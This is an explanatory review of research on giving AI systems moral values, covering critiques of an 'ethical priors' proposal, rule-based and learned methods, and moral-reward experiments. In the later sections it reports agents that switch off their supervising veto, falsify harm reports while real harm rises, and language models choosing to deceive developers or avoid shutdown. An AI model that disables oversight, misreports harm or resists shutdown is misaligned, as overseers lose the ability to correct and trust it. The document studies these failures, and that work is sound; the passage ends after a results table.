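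The example goes wrong because it encodes a value as a belief. The prior should express how likely the patient is to be ill, which evidence can then correct. How bad it would be to miss the illness is a value judgment that belongs in the loss function. If an agent learns from reward, that judgment belongs in the reward or in a constraint, and the agent uses its prior over facts to estimate what each action will do.

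People can also hold beliefs about morality, and a prior over these makes more sense. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* describes treating moral philosophy like fitting a curve to scientific data. Beckstead considers people's moral intuitions especially noisy and biased, so he would rely on them less and on moral priors more. A robot could assign a probability of 0.7 to the view that hurting people for profit is always wrong, but it would still need a rule for acting on that belief.

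### What the critics said

Two commenters criticised the post. The first objected that a prior has to score models, but the post's method scores situations. In Bayesian learning with a neural network, each hypothesis is a whole model, meaning one particular setting of all the weights. An ethical prior should therefore score each model on, for example, how much it respects life.

Of the two robots, one learned to avoid people and the other learned to avoid roofs, but they make the same trips in the training town, so a network that scores situations gives both the same scores. A prior over models would have to assign a lower probability to the robot that avoids roofs, based on how the two differ internally. The commenter considers this a challenging and important problem and finds no plausible plan in the post for solving it.

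The same commenter argued that the method amounts to ordinary training. Designers already improve a model's behaviour with labelled examples and human feedback, and the post does not explain why putting the result into a prior first would help. Language models usually learn from a large body of text, then from people's ratings of their answers. Starting with ethical weights and doing the rest of the training afterwards would roughly reverse this order, which the commenter thought unlikely to work. Experiments can test this prediction by measuring whether early moral training lasts.

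The commenter did see a use for learning a prior where people can't give reliable feedback. If people give high ratings to answers that only seem helpful, a capable model may learn to produce such answers. A good prior would help the model correct for these rating errors, but the post does not mention this problem. Christiano's proposal to search for plausible background assumptions comes closer to addressing it, since it aims to guide predictions when the data alone don't settle the answer.

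The second commenter said that the main problem is quantifying ethics, which the post assumes is already solved. On this view, consulting experts and drafting precise sentences won't help until someone specifies what the system represents internally, what it observes, and how its moral views change in response.

*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems* shows a reply only to the second commenter. The author answered that researchers already build quantitative models of emotions and intelligence, so difficulty alone is no reason to give up. The author also suggested combining neural networks with logic and stored knowledge, defended consulting experts, and argued that an approximation of morality can produce better outcomes than no ethics. The post answers some other objections in advance, saying for instance that updating would keep priors from being too rigid and that testing and oversight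 would guard against harmful biases.

An approximation can help, but the medical example shows that a poor one can do more harm than having none. The reply also doesn't address the first commenter's objections, which are more damaging because they would apply even if experts agreed on every label.

Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI put online, resembles the networks that the post proposes training on labelled scenarios. It was a language model trained partly on people's moral judgements, and it gave short verdicts on any situation a user typed in. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen recalls that Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children but accepted genocide to save a certain number of people. Simple keywords could trigger such answers. Within weeks, its makers added disclaimers that it was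 only a research experiment.

Delphi predates today's chatbots, so its mistakes are weak evidence about how a current model would respond. But they illustrate how a network can learn from human labels and still respond to the wrong feature, as the delivery robot did with roofs.

### From fixed rules to pure learning

The LessWrong procedure combines top-down and bottom-up methods, because people choose the principles but most of the numbers come from examples. Tennant and colleagues arrange such methods on a continuum, with most existing ones near the ends. The table lists some positions, from most top-down to most bottom-up.

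| Method | What people specify | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | All the moral rules | Nothing about morality |
| Learning under a rule-based supervisor | Norms that exclude some actions | How to do its task with the remaining actions |
| Moral rewards | A score for moral behaviour or outcomes | Which actions earn the score |
| Constitutional AI | Written principles | How to apply them, based on other models' judgements |
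| Learning from human feedback or examples | No moral principle | What people seem to prefer |

Conflicting rules can leave a robot unable to act. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot stays motionless because moving in any direction would make it more likely to break one of its laws, and this puts its human colleagues in danger. Tennant and colleagues note that experimenters have found similar deadlocks in real robots. The rule-based supervisor in the table normally gives the agent only the actions that comply with every norm, but to avoid deadlock, it offers a less strict set if there are none.

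Constitutional AI, a method for training chatbots, uses language models to judge a chatbot's answers against written principles. Some of the principles come from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and companies' terms of service. A reward model learns from these judgements, and its scores serve as the reward for training the chatbot. People can inspect the principles, but their effect depends on how the judging models interpret them.

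Tennant and colleagues favour the middle of the continuum because it can combine principles that regulators can inspect with learning that adapts to new situations. Putting a written principle in the reward also reduces the opportunities for reward hacking, and it may protect the agent from bad examples an attacker has planted in its data. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* adds that explicit principles can make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to examine.

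Mixing the two approaches doesn't automatically remove the problems of each. A penalty for harm still requires a definition of harm, and the robot trained with it may still learn to avoid roofs. Tennant and colleagues found few existing mixed systems to compare, although some researchers have trained agents with moral rewards.

#### Where the idea came from

Tennant and colleagues credit Wendell Wallach and his co-authors with applying the two traditions to machine morality and recommending a hybrid. Wallach and Allen developed the idea in a series of papers, including *Artificial Morality* (2005), written with Smit, and in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Allen traces the idea to a paper he wrote with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser in 2000.

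*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gives reasons to doubt that either approach would be enough. Moral theories often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and no computer can work through the endless consequences of an action. Training a machine the way people raise a child may be more practical, but raising children doesn't reliably produce moral people.

Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, counts a robot that explores and receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour as bottom-up, while Tennant and colleagues put moral rewards in the middle of their later continuum between top-down and bottom-up. The later classification seems better for priors, because somebody has to decide what is praiseworthy before the robot can be rewarded for it.

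Wallach and Allen also wanted principles to do more than shape training. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen describes moral agency as a mixture of processes that often work at different speeds. People can ask some questions before acting, but often have to return to them afterwards and adjust how they will respond next time. *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of their book, uses virtues as a model. People can describe honesty explicitly but seem to acquire it by practice. A robot trained with a moral reward and then deployed would have practised, but might have no way to reflect on the principle.

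### Whose principles

Every method on the continuum requires a choice of values. Even when a system learns only from feedback, its designers choose whose feedback to collect. Wallach wrote in 2009 that the values in such machines are largely those of the engineers who build them or the companies that employ them. Tennant and colleagues leave the choice outside the scope of their work and treat the values as interchangeable, so users can insert their own.

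The LessWrong post proposes that researchers look for principles that many traditions share, including utilitarian, Confucian, Buddhist and African ethics. They would then consult experts, survey the public in many countries, and check the results against international law. They would refine or discard principles that caused too much conflict, rank the rest, and keep collecting feedback as society's values changed. The author admits that universal agreement is unrealistic and that difficult judgements would remain.

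An ethical principle is difficult to turn into a prior when people agree on the principle but disagree about its weight. Nearly everyone surveyed might say that the delivery robot should avoid hurting people. But suppose three equally large groups put the harm of taking the quick route through the arcade at 2, 3 and 14 points, and the robot should take the slow route only if the harm exceeds 4 points. Whoever combines these estimates determines the route by choosing the average or the median. The average is 6.3, which favours the slow route, but the median is 3, which favours the quick one, as do the estimates of two of the three groups.

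Agreement also doesn't prove that a principle is right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that someone can reasonably defend, and that we learn about the two in different ways. A survey is a good way to learn about preferences, but moving from preferences to what a machine ought to do requires a moral argument, because of the gap that the philosopher David Hume identified between "is" and "ought".

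Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that if people have a moral belief because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. This would weaken the post's appeal to moral precepts that cultures share. It would also weaken the comparison with inborn intuitions, since evolution is most likely to have shaped those.

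Allen told Carnegie Council that philosophers can't simply tell engineers which ethical theory to implement, because they tend to qualify their statements heavily and are left with competing theories. He also doubts that a company can solve the problem by putting ten people in a room and telling each to represent a different group. He thinks the process needs much more structure.

Another option is to make the values adjustable. Allen and colleagues ask whether a robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its work for its owner, and whether the owner should be able to choose. An adjustable setting allows for differences between owners, but the stranger has no control over it. If the delivery company can set the penalty for harm, it can choose 3 points and send the robot through the arcade. The people inside would be safer if somebody else set a minimum penalty.

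The course notes *Artificial intelligence, values, and alignment* ask who has the right to make these decisions in a world of competing values, and whether anyone can align AI without some people imposing their views on others. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Morality first?* that developers have no good reason to build systems that respond to moral values before other kinds of value, and that doing so could distort the result.

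Some authors would avoid choosing a single set of principles. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which would give several moral views a share of the influence. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that an AI spread its confidence over many value systems, within fixed constitutional limits, and change this distribution only as much as a new moral argument or experience requires.

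Suppose the delivery robot gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two value systems that forbid the quick route, and 0.2 to one that permits it. A new argument justifies a total weight of 0.9 for forbidding it. The smallest change that reaches this total, measured by KL divergence, raises the first two weights to 0.5625 and 0.3375 and lowers the third to 0.1. The first two keep their original ratio because the argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. This is a real prior over values, unlike the 80% in the medical example. But people still have to choose the value systems, their starting weights and the constitutional limits.

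## Experiments that train agents with moral rewards

Moral rewards fall in the middle of the continuum between fixed rules and pure learning, because people write the reward and the agent learns how to earn it. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* advises researchers to treat it as established that standard methods can produce much ethical behaviour, and to focus on how to represent ethics in the rewards and constraints. Most experiments use games, where researchers can measure how much an agent gains from selfish or harmful behaviour.

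### What each reward makes optimal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version they earn these points, with the first player's points listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

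Defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

A utilitarian reward gives the agent the sum of both players' points. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to the agent's reward whatever the other player does, so the best policy is to always cooperate, even with a player who always defects.

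A duty-based (deontological) reward depends on the agent's own action. The agent loses ξ points if it defects when the other player cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. If the other player defected, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, so the reward doesn't favor either.

The designer can also add the duty penalty to the game's own points. After the other player has cooperated, defecting then gains 1 point and loses ξ, so the agent should cooperate if ξ is greater than 1. After a defection there is no penalty, and the agent should defect for the extra point. Counting only the current round, the best responses are:

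| Reward | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game points | Defect | Defect |
| Game points with a duty penalty above 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Duty penalty alone | Cooperate | Either |
| Sum of both players' points | Cooperate | Cooperate |

When the same players meet repeatedly, a selfish agent may also have a reason to cooperate. Suppose its opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. With a discount factor of γ, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and steady defection is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is worth more when γ is above 1/3. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat may therefore have learned nothing moral, so experimenters need to compare it with a selfish agent.

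### Simple agents that learn by playing each other

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi made that comparison with very simple agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each agent saw only the two players' previous moves and kept a table of Q-values for its two actions. Each pair of agents learned while playing 10,000 rounds, and the experimenters repeated each pairing 100 times. In this version of the game, a cooperator facing a defector earned 1 point instead of 0, and two defectors earned 2 each instead of 1.

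The selfish agent learned from its game points, while the moral agents learned from a moral reward instead, so they had no separate incentive to raise their own score. Besides the utilitarian and duty-based agents, the moral agents included a "kindness" agent that received a reward of 5 whenever it cooperated, an "equality" agent whose reward was higher when both players' points were similar, and an agent whose reward mixed these two.

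By the end of training, all the moral agents except the equality agent cooperated in every run. When two of them played each other, each earned 3 points per round, while two selfish agents earned 2 each. A selfish opponent exploited them every time, earning 4 points per round while they earned 1, half of what they would have earned by defecting. Adding the equality reward, weighted equally with the kindness reward, did not protect the kindness agent.

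The duty-based agent's reward gave it no reason to cooperate with a defector, so its constant cooperation probably came from the way the program broke ties. All its Q-values started at 0. After an opponent's defection, neither action brought a penalty, and the agent could always avoid penalties later, so both values should have stayed at exactly 0. With the same moral reward, a different tie-breaking rule could have produced an agent that was much harder to exploit.

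The equality agent's reward was

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two players' points. This equals 1 when both cooperate and earn 3, but it also equals 1 when both defect and earn 2. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. The equality agent also exploited cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues traced this to unfinished learning, and with more rounds the agent slowly became cooperative. Even so, the formula gives no reason to prefer a good outcome for both players to an equally shared bad one.

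Moral agents lost less when selfish players had less reason to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for everyone, the selfish agent exploited the cooperative moral agents in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation earns the highest score, the selfish agent cooperated with them in more than 55% of runs.

These agents had only a table of eight numbers and no concept of another person, so they learned nothing that would apply outside the game. The experiment is more informative about what happens when agents with different rewards learn together. For example, if the delivery robot always gave way, a competitor's robot could learn to push in front of it.

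### A language model in the same game

A language model can read descriptions of many situations, so what it learns in one game might affect its behaviour elsewhere. In *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, presented at a 2025 conference, the same researchers therefore trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, on the Prisoner's Dilemma with utilitarian and duty-based rewards. The game used the payoffs in the first table above, and the model's opponents were a tit-for-tat program and another language model that was also learning.

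The utilitarian and duty-based runs replaced the game points with the moral reward. Another run added the duty penalty to the game points. The experimenters also trained a model on game points first, so that it developed a selfish strategy. When they then switched to a moral reward, the model unlearned that strategy.

Some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with two players and two actions, but this is weak evidence that the model had learned a principle. A model trained on the utilitarian reward might have learned to maximise everyone's combined points, or to pick whichever option looks cooperative. Both habits produce the same moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so telling them apart requires a game in which cooperating lowers the combined points.

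*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the test games were so close to the training game, and the training so long, that the results cannot establish general moral learning. It also objects that the reward applied only to the model's choices and not to its reasoning, which makes it harder to find out why the model chose as it did. The researchers themselves proposed training on many different environments as the next step.

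### From number games to other environments

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 follow-up, tested a much larger change of setting. The experimenters trained language models with moral rewards on games that consisted only of numbers, with no moral language, and then placed them in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. The training reduced harmful actions in those environments by up to 35%.

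Training on repeated public goods games produced the reduction, but training on two-player games of reciprocity did not. In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows by a factor m and is then divided equally. Each point a player contributes therefore returns m/n points to that player and m points to the group. If four players share a pot that doubles, a contributor gets back half a point for each point given and the group gets 2, so a selfish player gives nothing and a utilitarian gives everything.

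The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a game of reciprocity between two players, so this result raises further doubt about how far the earlier training would have transferred. One possible explanation is that a model can do well with a single partner by learning how to answer that partner's last move, but in a larger group it has to consider how its choice affects everyone. *Pedagogical Games* also found that training transferred only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability, so a reward that worked for one model may not work for another.

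The 35% is the largest reduction, not the average. If a model had been taking 20 harmful actions in every 100, the best training would have reduced that to 13. A fall in harmful actions also has to be compared with the task score, because a model that attempted less would probably do less harm.

Language models differ greatly in how they play such games even without special training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game into stories where the moral choice earned the model fewer points. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for one model to 76.3% for another. The experiment also varied the type of game, the moral context, the opponent's behaviour and whether the model's survival was at stake. A model's choices in one version of a game may therefore be a poor guide to its choices in another, let alone outside games.

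### A learned conscience in text adventures

An older experiment, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), gave agents richer moral choices in 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which players type commands such as "open door". Over six months, annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and marked morally significant events. They rated each harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3.

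The games often reward bad behaviour. In expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent chose among commands suggested by GPT-2, an early language model, and learned a Q-value for each from the game's score. Its "conscience" was a second language model that had learned to recognise wrongdoing from a collection of everyday moral judgements. The conscience read each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I". If its score for immorality f(a) was above a threshold τ, the agent subtracted 10 from that action's value:

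Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Ten points was enough to rule out most such actions, so this prior behaved more like a hard constraint than a moral reward. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a true moral reward, which subtracted 0.5 points from the game reward after each immoral action. They tested both methods with the learned conscience and with the annotators' labels. The table shows the total severity of immoral acts per episode and the share of the available score the agent earned.

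| Agent | Immorality | Score earned |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned conscience, lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned conscience, lower action values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotators' labels, lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotators' labels, lower action values | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned conscience reduced immorality by 39% when it changed action values. The paper's text gives 64% in one place, but its figures don't support that number. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the total reduction. In the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter on average.

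Changing the action values may have worked better because the agent didn't have to act immorally to learn about the penalty. With this method, the agent behaved better throughout training, not just at the end. But the comparison also favours this method, because its deduction of 10 is much larger than the other method's 0.5. An advantage of penalising the agent after it acts is that the penalty can take the consequences into account, while a conscience given only the text "I take the lamp" has no information about whether the lamp belongs to somebody.

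The results with the annotators' labels suggest that most of the remaining immorality came from the conscience's mistakes. It answered only 63.4% of a difficult set of moral questions correctly. A conscience trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is did worse overall, with an immorality of 2.44, but it reduced the most serious acts from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode.

The conscience barely lowered the agent's score, but the agent had few points to lose. It earned less than 4% of the available points, even though the experimenters started some episodes as much as 80% of the way through a game. The expert solutions earned every point and had an average immorality score of 14.12, although their writers had avoided most unnecessary wrongdoing. An agent skilled enough to finish the games would probably have to give up more points to behave well.

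An agent with an untrained network, choosing among GPT-2's suggestions, scored 2.75 for immorality. The fully trained agent scored only slightly higher, at 3.13, so much of the bad behaviour was probably already in the suggestions. Today's language models are far better at both playing and moral judgement, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Calculating how much weight morality needs

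In the text adventures, the experimenters chose the size of the penalty by hand. The ethical embedding method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead calculates a weight that is high enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), such a weight exists whenever there is at least one ethical policy.

The reason is the same threshold that applied to the delivery robot's two routes, extended to every policy. Let π* be an ethical-optimal policy and π any policy with a lower ethical value. Let V₀ be a policy's expected task reward and Vₑ its expected ethical reward. The agent prefers π* to π if the weight w satisfies

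w > [V₀(π) − V₀(π*)] / [Vₑ(π*) − Vₑ(π)]

An environment with finitely many situations and actions has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. One of them gives the largest ratio, and any weight above that ratio is enough.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applied the method to a simulated agent that had instructions to carry out, a duty not to push people and a duty to rescue them. A weight of 0.53 was enough for ethical behaviour if the agent always began in the same state, but guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every state required a weight of 3.56. An agent trained with the lower weight could behave ethically in ordinary use but put its task first if something unexpected moved it into an unfamiliar state.

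The study compared this agent with one that reasons about its duties and strictly ranks them. The agent with the calculated weight learned that it could delay going to a person and still arrive in time. This presumably let it get more of its task done without giving up the rescue. But this strategy relies on the simulation being accurate about how long people can wait. A designer unsure of that might prefer the agent that hurries.

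#### What good behaviour costs in points

Singh and colleagues measured how much moral training lowered agents' scores in Craftax, a game where agents could win points by killing harmless animals. An agent trained only on game points averaged 37.05 and killed at least one animal in 95% of games. The strictest version of each method nearly eliminated killing and scored about 31, or 84% as much. The agents could eat plants instead, so the game was still playable without killing animals.

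A weak moral reward had much less effect. One agent lost the equivalent of 1 point for each animal it killed, but the first kill was worth roughly 2.5 points. The agent scored 35.3 and still killed in 76% of games, as expected when the penalty is smaller than the gain.

Allowing one kill per game reduced the loss in score from about 6 points to 3. Allowing two or four earned no more than allowing one, which suggests that most of the incentive was for the first kill. In another task, agents could cut only a limited amount of wood. When Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar scores, agents exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 10% of games under a rule that judged each game separately, compared with 55% under a constraint on the average across games.

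Singh and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn the moral rule from examples. They used their written rule to label which of two games was better, trained a network on these comparisons, and used its output as the agent's reward. For the rule against killing animals, this learned reward worked about as well as the written rule. It failed for a rule against attacking distant enemies, because the worst of the example games contained only one violation. As a result, the network rated a game with three violations above an equally high-scoring game with one. The agent lost about 1.5 points and was no safer, since agents almost never broke this rule even without training on it.

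The experiment used one game and three runs of each method, so the 16% loss is not a general figure for ethical behaviour. The loss in another setting depends on how much reward harmful actions bring there and whether the agent has a good alternative.

### Rewards learned from a caregiver

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner let an agent learn its internal reward from feedback, whereas the other experiments in this section began with a moral rule or a set of moral judgements. A simulated caregiver taught the agent to reach a green square. The agent lost 0.045 points for each step forward and earned 0.4 for reaching the square while the caregiver was present. A trip of four steps was therefore worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points with the caregiver and −0.18 without. An ordinary agent gave up when the caregiver left because its best policy was then not to move forward at all. The agent with an internal reward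 kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver stayed.

The internal reward also helped the agent adapt to harder environments. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. They compared an agent that stopped learning, one that kept learning from its internal reward, and one that kept learning from the caregiver. The agent with the internal reward did better than the one that stopped learning and did not do measurably worse than the one with the caregiver.

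A likely reason is that a value can be easier to generalise than a skill. The agent had to find new routes around the extra obstacles, but the green square was still the goal. As long as the internal reward responded to the square, the agent could use that reward to relearn the skill. Each doubling of the feedback the agent had received cut the prediction error about tenfold.

In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping a second player. A boulder blocked that player's path to the green square, and the agent could pick it up and move it. The caregiver gave a reward only when the second player reached the square. After 2,400 episodes, the caregiver left. The agent kept helping in new layouts, while an agent without an internal reward stopped.

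Helping lowered the agent's reward by only a few hundredths of a point per step, and it had no other task with a higher reward. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep a learned reward for helping when nobody is watching, but not that it would resist a competing reward, such as the delivery robot's 4 extra points for going through the arcade.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that the timing of praise matters. A human caregiver might naturally praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, since its part was done. The agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, and might keep moving them when nobody needed to get past.

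## Do built-in values survive later training and larger rewards?

Most experiments with moral rewards end when training does, and the rewards stay the same size throughout. A value built into an agent that stays in use has to last beyond its initial training. A larger reward can outweigh the value, so that the agent still counts harm against an action but takes it anyway. Later training can also overwrite the value by changing the weights that store it.

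Larger rewards and later training have each already undone the delivery robot's built-in values. With a penalty of 5 points for harm, the robot kept out of the arcade until all the task rewards grew tenfold. With starting weights from careful couriers, it kept out until ordinary training changed those weights. Protection against one problem may not help with the other. A ban on harmful actions holds however large the rewards are, but if the robot relies on a network to recognise harm, later training can still damage that network.

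### A small world with thirsty people

Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" but did not supply a mechanism. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) builds one for a very small simulated world and proves what it can withstand.

A few people in this world sometimes become thirsty and ask for water. The agent has two steps to meet each request, and missing that deadline counts as a lapse. It can give someone water, replace the water (which may be poisoned), or do its own task for a reward r. It can also do a faster version of the task for r + 1, which uses up the time left to help. Giving clean water to the person who asked earns 3 points, as a token of thanks.

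A supervising network trains the agent and is then removed. The agent has three parts. The first is a fixed list of harms, which grades outcomes 1 for no harm, 0.2 for a lapse and 0 for poisoning. The second is a learned network that gives each possible action an acceptability g between 0 and 1. The third is a policy that learns from the agent's own reward. When the agent acts, a veto serves as a hard constraint, limiting the policy to actions with g of at least 1/2 or, if there are none, to those with the highest g.

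Balogh's first theorem shows why the list of harms has to come from outside. If an agent learns only from its own reward, and that reward, the agent's inputs and the way the world works don't depend on which outcomes count as harm, then relabelling the outcomes doesn't change training. The agent ends up with the same weights whether thirst is bad or good for people. When Balogh reversed every label in the simulation, the trained policy was bit-for-bit identical.

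The proof takes one line, and the result is close to a tautology. Still, it shows that concern for people won't appear by itself in an agent whose training never depends on what happens to them. It doesn't rule out learning concern from richer sources, and Balogh says it leaves open whether a language model's knowledge about care has an effect. The thanks in this world are one signal that does depend on people, but they give the agent a reason to help only while they bring more reward than its own task.

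### What a larger reward can outbid

A fixed penalty fails in Balogh's world, as it did for the delivery robot. In a single choice between helping for 3 points and working for r points, even a penalty of 1,000 for ignoring the request is too small once r exceeds 1,003.

A multiplicative gate looks sturdier than a fixed penalty because the amount it removes grows with the reward. It multiplies the value of a harmful action by g. If g is 0.5, the delivery robot's quick route is worth 5 points instead of 10, and its slow route is worth 6. If both rewards grow tenfold, the values are 50 and 60, and the robot still takes the slow route. But if only the quick route's reward grows, the robot switches to that route once the reward passes 12.

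Balogh's agent goes on acting after each choice, so the gate also multiplies the value of its future. Suppose a request has one step left, and let V be the value of everything that follows if the agent continues to help people. With a discount factor of 0.95, helping now is worth 3 + 0.95V, and working instead is worth

g(r + 0.95V)

V grows with r and is about 15.3r when r is large, so 0.95V is about 14.54r and the 3 points of thanks hardly matter. Working then beats helping if

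g(r + 14.54r) > 14.54r

which happens when g is above 14.54/15.54, or about 0.936. With g at 0.95, a large enough r makes the agent ignore requests. With g at 0.9, ignoring one costs a tenth of the agent's future, about 1.5r, which is more than it can earn from one step of work.

A gate below the threshold can still fail if one harmful action carries a large enough bonus. With r = 1, the bonus has to exceed 36 points for a gate of 0.5, 3,391 for a gate of 0.01 and about 34 million for a gate of one in a million. A stricter gate raises the bonus needed, but that bonus is still finite.

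No reward can override the veto, because the agent compares rewards only among permitted actions. Balogh also proves that a method that adjusts actions' values always leads the agent to choose a permitted action if, and only if, every adjusted value a banned action can have is lower than every value the best permitted action can have. A fixed penalty meets this condition when the agent's values are limited. For example, if they always lie between −100 and 100, any penalty above 200 is enough. Squeezing all values into the range from 0 to 1 and then adding 1 to those of permitted actions also meets the condition.

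During training, the supervisor stops the agent whenever it proposes something harmful, and the agent earns nothing more from that attempt. This veto doesn't protect the supervisor when the agent can switch it off. Balogh calculated that the agent prefers to do so when the thanks are worth less than about 0.82 of the reward for its own task. In Balogh's test, with thanks of 3 and a task reward of 6, agents trained with the veto frequently switched the supervisor off in all five runs.

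### Harm that arrives a step later

How well a veto works depends on how it measures harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and a request has two steps left. If the agent does its own task first, nobody is harmed during that step, but on the next step it can only poison someone or miss the deadline. Replacing the water immediately would have left time to help safely. The measure has to grade each action by the worst harm that would follow even if the agent then acted as well as possible. Doing its own task gets 0.2 by this standard, although its immediate grade is 1.

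In one test, Balogh trained agents in a world with two people, removed the supervisor, and moved them to a world with four. The reward for their own task then rose from 2 to 60 while their policies kept learning. In all five runs, the measure never permitted a wrong action, and harm stayed at the lowest possible level. The comparison agents' measure, which covered only immediate harm, permitted the mistake with the poisoned water from the start. Four of these five agents were causing harm by the end of the phase in which the reward was 60.

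The measure worked for new people because it held one number for each of 27 roles, which don't include anyone's name. A role describes whether someone is waiting, how much time is left, whether the water is clean, and how the action relates to the person. An earlier agent that had learned the names of two people failed in 25% to 33% of cases involving a third person.

### Keeping a judgement while the network changes

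In that test, the agent's reward could not change the measure. In most networks, different abilities share inner layers, so learning a new task can blur a distinction that the measure depends on. Balogh's second method lets the shared layers change but checks every training step before accepting it.

The check uses a list of protected examples, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. After a proposed step, the program looks for a new final layer that would still classify every example correctly, by a margin of at least m and with weights no larger in total than B. Such a layer exists exactly when

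Bρ ≥ m

where ρ measures how well the shared layers separate acceptable examples from unacceptable ones. If B is 10 and m is 0.5, for example, ρ has to be at least 0.05. If a full step would bring ρ below that limit, the program tries a half step, then a quarter, and eventually rejects the change.

Balogh tested this method in the water world and in a second world where people request a spoken reply and one word is harmful. Balogh gave three small networks, each with 64 shared units, further training that deliberately made the harmful and harmless words look alike to them. Without the check, one network came to permit harmful speech in 18 cases. The other two banned every action in 126 and 18 of 162 situations, which would leave people without help.

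With the check, all three networks kept every required judgement and learned the new task, reducing their errors on it by 78–87%. But the check slowed learning, and in one run it rejected 72 of 120 proposed steps completely.

The protected networks then acted from all 162 starting situations, in 486 episodes total. They completed all 270 speech episodes without using the harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in any episode. In 54 of the water episodes some harm was unavoidable, and the agents missed the deadline instead of poisoning anyone. They earned 22.73 points for themselves on average, compared with 68.67 for an agent with no veto, so behaving well reduced their own reward by about two thirds.

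#### What the guarantee depends on

These episodes lasted at most two actions, and an exact model of each world had supplied the correct label for every role. The guarantee also assumes that nothing can alter the veto or the rule for accepting updates. Balogh does not show in general whether an agent that could remove these protections would choose to keep them, as Hinton expects a system with maternal instincts to do.

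Small changes to the world can break the guarantee. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the 27 roles no longer covered every case. With two requests and two steps left, the agent has no time to work before serving both people, but the old roles grouped this situation with a single request. Even in a world with only two people, the old measure allowed eight unsafe actions.

The measure also needs accurate information about what happens to people. For the delivery robot, that means counting injuries rather than complaints. In another test, the agent was given the ability to falsify reports of harm, and a measure trained on those reports learned to score falsification favorably. Real harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level, while reported harm was zero. With a measure based on what actually happened to people, harm stayed at the unavoidable level.

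Balogh leaves open whether a large language model forms anything like these roles. Without them, nobody could list every protected example, and the proof would not apply.

### Moral material in a language model's first training

The first commenter on the LessWrong proposal doubted that moral training would work if most of a model's other training came afterwards. Experimenters can test this directly in language models by putting moral material into pretraining and measuring how much of its effect remains after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to answer users. Some developers add a stage between the two, called midtraining, which uses a smaller and more selective set of documents.

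In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before post-training. Two of the models were also trained on additional text, about 1% as much, describing AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's text and badly in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

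| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
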